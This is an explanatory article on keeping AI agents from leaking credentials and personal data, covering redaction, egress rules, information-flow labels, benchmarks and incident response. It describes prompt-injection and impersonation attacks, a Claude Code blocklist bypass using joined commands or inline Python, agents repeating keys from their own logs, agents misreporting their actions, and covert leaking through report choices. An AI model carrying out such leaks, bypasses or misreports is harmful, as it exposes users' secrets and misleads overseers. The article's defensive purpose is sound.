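Finding personal data takes much longer than finding keys. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) reports that a secret scanner added about 0.01 milliseconds to each check, while a personal-data detector added about 2.4 seconds. These timings are preliminary, and the two tools together took less time than the detector alone, which suggests that the order of the tests affected the results. But the gap is so large that an operator could scan every entry for keys immediately and run the slower detector in the background, before anyone can open the log.

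The harness can send its log to a separate service that accepts new entries from the agent's machine but does not let the agent read or change old ones. In SafeClawArena, agents opened their own gateway logs to answer harmless questions and repeated the keys they found. An agent that cannot read its logs cannot repeat keys from them, but it also cannot use them to correct its own work, so the operator may have to give it a short, redacted history of the current task.

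Redaction can make faults harder to diagnose. Kenney and colleagues tested a connection to an economic data service that failed because the broker put the key in a request header and the service expected it in the web address. Removing the whole header from the log would hide this mistake, but replacing only the key's value would leave it visible. The harness can also add a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the key with a separate secret, so an engineer can tell whether two requests used the same key.

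Investigators may need more than this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathers advice from 23 experts on how to report security incidents that involve agents. Its list of useful evidence includes full message histories, reasoning, tool results and authentication tokens. A fingerprint could replace the tokens in most investigations, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted message from its fingerprint. An operator who needs the full record can encrypt it, store it separately from the everyday log and require two people to open it.

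Deleting old logs limits how much a thief can take, but it destroys evidence. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker tampers with an agent gradually. A reasonable compromise is to keep the redacted log longer than the full record.

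### Limits on outgoing data

The bicycle shop's agent needs to contact the payment service, the order database, the courier and the customer. A firewall can block every other destination, which would stop the agent from uploading a log to a stranger's website.

A list of permitted addresses needs to be combined with rules about actions when one address allows both safe and unsafe ones. A software company has to permit GitHub, for instance, but a ban on creating public repositories would have stopped the screenshot leaks. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the type of request, the exact path and the user's rights as well as the address, and preventing redirects from sending a key to another address.

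Such rules are easy to get around if they only inspect the text of a command. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a March 2026 fault in Claude Code. When several commands were joined on one line, the program checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. An agent could also perform a forbidden operation inside a short Python program, which the text check did not interpret. A rule that the operating system or the network enforces does not depend on how the agent words the command.

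The operator can also require a person to approve outgoing data. But people who receive many approval requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. Approval works better if the agent rarely asks and each request names the data and the recipient instead of showing a long command.

Another option is to separate the model that reads outside content from the one that can act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing that text.

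Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a hidden line telling agents to attach their latest log. The quarantined model extracts the amount due, and the harness stores it under a name such as "amount 1". The privileged model passes that name to the payment tool, and the harness fills in the number. Only the quarantined model reads the hidden line, and it cannot open a log or send an email. The invoice could still mislead it into extracting the wrong amount, so separation protects the choice of actions better than the values used in them.

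### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses a rule outside the model to decide where the data may go. One common label is the set of people who may read an item. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of two items, then anything the agent derives from both gets the label

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

and the harness lets the agent send z to a group of recipients D only if D ⊆ R(z), meaning that everyone in D is a permitted reader.

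Suppose the customer and the support staff may read her order, but only the staff may read the note about her suspected abuse of the returns policy. Only the staff may then read a summary based on both, so the harness stops the agent from sending it to her. This happens even if the summary doesn't mention the note, because the summary's label depends on what the model read, not what it wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this over-restriction among the open problems, along with deciding who may relax a label and how finely to divide the context window into labelled parts.

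Another label records whether data is trusted. If the agent reads an email from outside, everything it derives from that email is also labelled untrusted, and the harness can block payments and other important actions based on it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines labels with the two-model arrangement. A privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL's rules for individual tools can express finer limits than simple labels, but its guarantees depend on someone writing each rule correctly.

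*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted tool results from the model and shows names in their place, as in the invoice example. The model can open a hidden result if it has to, but its context then becomes untrusted and the harness restricts what it can do next.

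### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
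|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four task types, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid by design. A stronger model helped, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

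*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison understates the value of labels, because an agent without them would in practice need a person's approval before every important action. The paper's system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the model the rules that apply, so that it can take them into account when planning. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user once to trust a whole email, rather than asking before each action based on it.

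With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every important action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any. FIDES finished 50.1% this way and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. Labels could therefore help an operator who already relies on approvals, but an operator who lets agents act freely would see fewer tasks completed after adding them.

CaMeL involves a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, which may have affected CaMeL's score. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

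*Language-Based Agent Control* tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5) on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed four to six tasks with its rules on and 13 to 17 with them off. The paper's own system, ELBA, which lets an agent read data and revise its plan under similar rules, completed eight to ten. Even with better models, then, the rules still reduce the number of tasks completed, at least for messaging, where the rules themselves block much of the work.

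The same models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks even without rules. To test a worse case, the researchers altered ELBA so that its helper agents received only the attacker's instruction. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they cannot easily plan before seeing it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose model writes a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add new steps to the plan, but a fake button could still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

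### When the user is the one asking for the secret

CaMeL and FIDES defend against outside content and assume that the user is honest. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets an agent send data to someone who is not a permitted reader if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. A support agent that treated every customer's message as trusted could therefore still give the log to a stranger. The bicycle shop has to treat each person in the chat as a recipient with limited rights.

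*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, a system that labels private records with their owners and intercepts every tool call that would send or share data. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the private records that the agent has read and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". That model does not see the conversation, so the attacker cannot prompt it directly.

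In one of their attacks, someone asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which looks like ordinary teamwork. The agent leaked 52.2% of the private items under a strict set of consent rules from Zhang and Yang's earlier work, and 0.5% with FLOWSEAL. In another attack, someone asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list about a person, and the remaining entries reveal the truth. FLOWSEAL cut that leak rate from 75.6% to 2.3%.

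FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% of the most useful alternative, but none of those tasks required private data. When the owner was willing to consent to a disclosure, FLOWSEAL shared the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. This is a serious drawback for an agent whose job includes sharing records with the right people. FLOWSEAL also took about 37% longer than an undefended agent.

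*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a harness that uses program code to protect secrets. It wraps the contents of secret files so that the agent can pass them to approved functions but sees only asterisks if it prints them. In 11 tests, a user either asked for secrets directly or impersonated someone in authority. Without the wrapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two tests and MiniMax M2.5 in eight. With it, neither leaked. However, the system shows the real contents on the user's screen, so it doesn't protect them from a user who has no right to see them.

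Labels also have to last as long as the data. FIDES discards them when a task ends, although the agent may have saved the data in its memory. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) goes further with GAAP, a system that records what the agent has disclosed to each outside service. If an airline already has the user's passport number, GAAP assumes that anything the airline sends back may contain that number, and asks the user before the agent forwards the airline's reply to a friend.

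GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its tests and reduced task success by at most 10%. But it treats the prompt as public, so users must refer to private data by name instead of including it. A customer who mentions her hospital stay in a chat message would not know to do this.

Even a correct label can miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks. If the bicycle shop's agent offered late delivery only to customers in hospital, the offer would reveal the hospital stay without containing any private text.

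### A safe way for an agent to report a failure

An owner needs to hear about failures, but failure reports can also leak data. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to get confidential information into the resulting report. They distinguish the evidence an operator stores from the part a report discloses, and leave open how much a report should disclose. For standardised reports, they recommend broad categories instead of free text. Broad categories would also work for reports inside a company.

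The bicycle shop could use a form like this:

| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and time | Harness | 4471, 14:05 |
| Task | Harness | Refund session 812 |
| Credential | Harness | Payment credential 3 |
| Destination | Harness | Customer chat 96 |
| What went wrong | Agent, from eight options | Wrong recipient |
| Kind of data | Agent, from eight options | Login token |
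| How far it got | Agent, from eight options | Outside the shop |

The harness fills in the facts in each report that it can establish itself, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. It uses references instead of keys, names and addresses. Only the engineers responsible for the agent can read the reports, and they sign in with their own work accounts, so the agent never has to judge whether someone is an engineer.

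Anyone in the chat can still tell the agent that it made a mistake. The agent can apologise, file a report and give the person the report number. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher's accusation led an agent to hand over other people's email records to put things right. With this defence, the agent could respond to such an accusation without sharing any records.

A hijacked agent could try to leak a secret through its choice of options, but this would be slow. Three fields with eight options each allow 8³ = 512 combinations, or 9 bits of information. A random code of 16 letters and digits, like the one Serpa and colleagues planted, contains about 95 bits, so the agent would need at least 11 reports to reveal it. Limiting the number of reports per task would make this harder. The reports would also reach only the shop's own engineers.

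A fixed list cannot cover a failure that nobody expected, so one of the eight options should be "other". An engineer who sees it should open the encrypted record. That record should also include a confession that the model is trained to write, listing every instruction it should have followed.

### One request for logs, two agents

Suppose a refund fails at the bicycle shop. The next day, a stranger in the customer chat claims to be an engineer at the payment company and asks for the log. The table compares an unprotected agent that complies with every request to an agent with the measures above.

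| Step | Undefended agent | Protected agent | What stops the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool's error report contains the login token | The token enters the context window | The model sees "payment credential 3" | The broker cleans the reply |
| The harness writes the log | The log contains the token and the customer's hospital stay | The log contains a reference and masks personal details | Redaction when writing |
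| The stranger asks for the log | The agent opens the file and pastes it into the chat | The agent has no tool that opens logs, and files a failure report | Separate storage |
| He asks what the agent remembers about the customer | The agent reads out its memory file | The harness blocks the reply | The label does not list him as a reader |
| He asks for a copy by email | The agent sends it to his address | The mail tool rejects the address | The egress limit |
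| He tries to use the token | He can issue refunds until the shop cancels it | He has no token, and the one from the failed refund has expired | The broker and the short lifetime |

A careful model might refuse the stranger even without protection, but he could try again with a more convincing story. That would not get him the token from the protected agent, because neither the model nor the log has it.

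The customer's private data is less secure. The personal-data detector might miss a remark about a hospital ward, and the label works only if the harness correctly identifies who is in the chat. A thief who had taken over the customer's account would be treated as the customer and could read anything she is allowed to read.

The shop's real engineer signs in to the log service and gets the redacted log, which includes the error message and the token's fingerprint. This is enough to find out, for example, that the token had expired. If the fault depends on something in the customer's order, the engineer has to ask a colleague to help open the full record, so a five-minute repair might take an hour.

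### After a leak

The owner should cancel the key at the service that issued it before checking whether anyone has used it. If the agent leaked a refresh token, the owner has to cancel that too. The shop should fix the error report before it installs a new long-lived key, or the next failed refund may leak the new key.

The next step is to check how the key was used since the earliest moment it could have leaked, not just since someone noticed. The best evidence is the issuing service's records, because the agent's own log shows only what the agent did. The owner should look for unfamiliar requests and for new users, keys and permissions. The thieves in the Dragos study, for example, tried to add users. Finding no misuse is reassuring, but someone may still have copied the key.

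Finally, the owner has to find the copies. They may be in chat channels, the agent's memory, backups, code repositories and their forks, or the records of the company that runs the model. The fingerprint helps find entries in redacted logs that refer to the same key, and an exact search can find the key itself elsewhere. Research that Kenney and colleagues cite found that many keys in public repositories still worked long after their owners had published them, so a forgotten copy of an active key can remain dangerous.

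Cancelling the key does not protect private data that leaked with it. If the log mentioned the customer's hospital stay, the shop can delete its own copies and ask everyone who received the log to do the same. It also has to tell the customer what they may have read, because it cannot be sure they will delete it.
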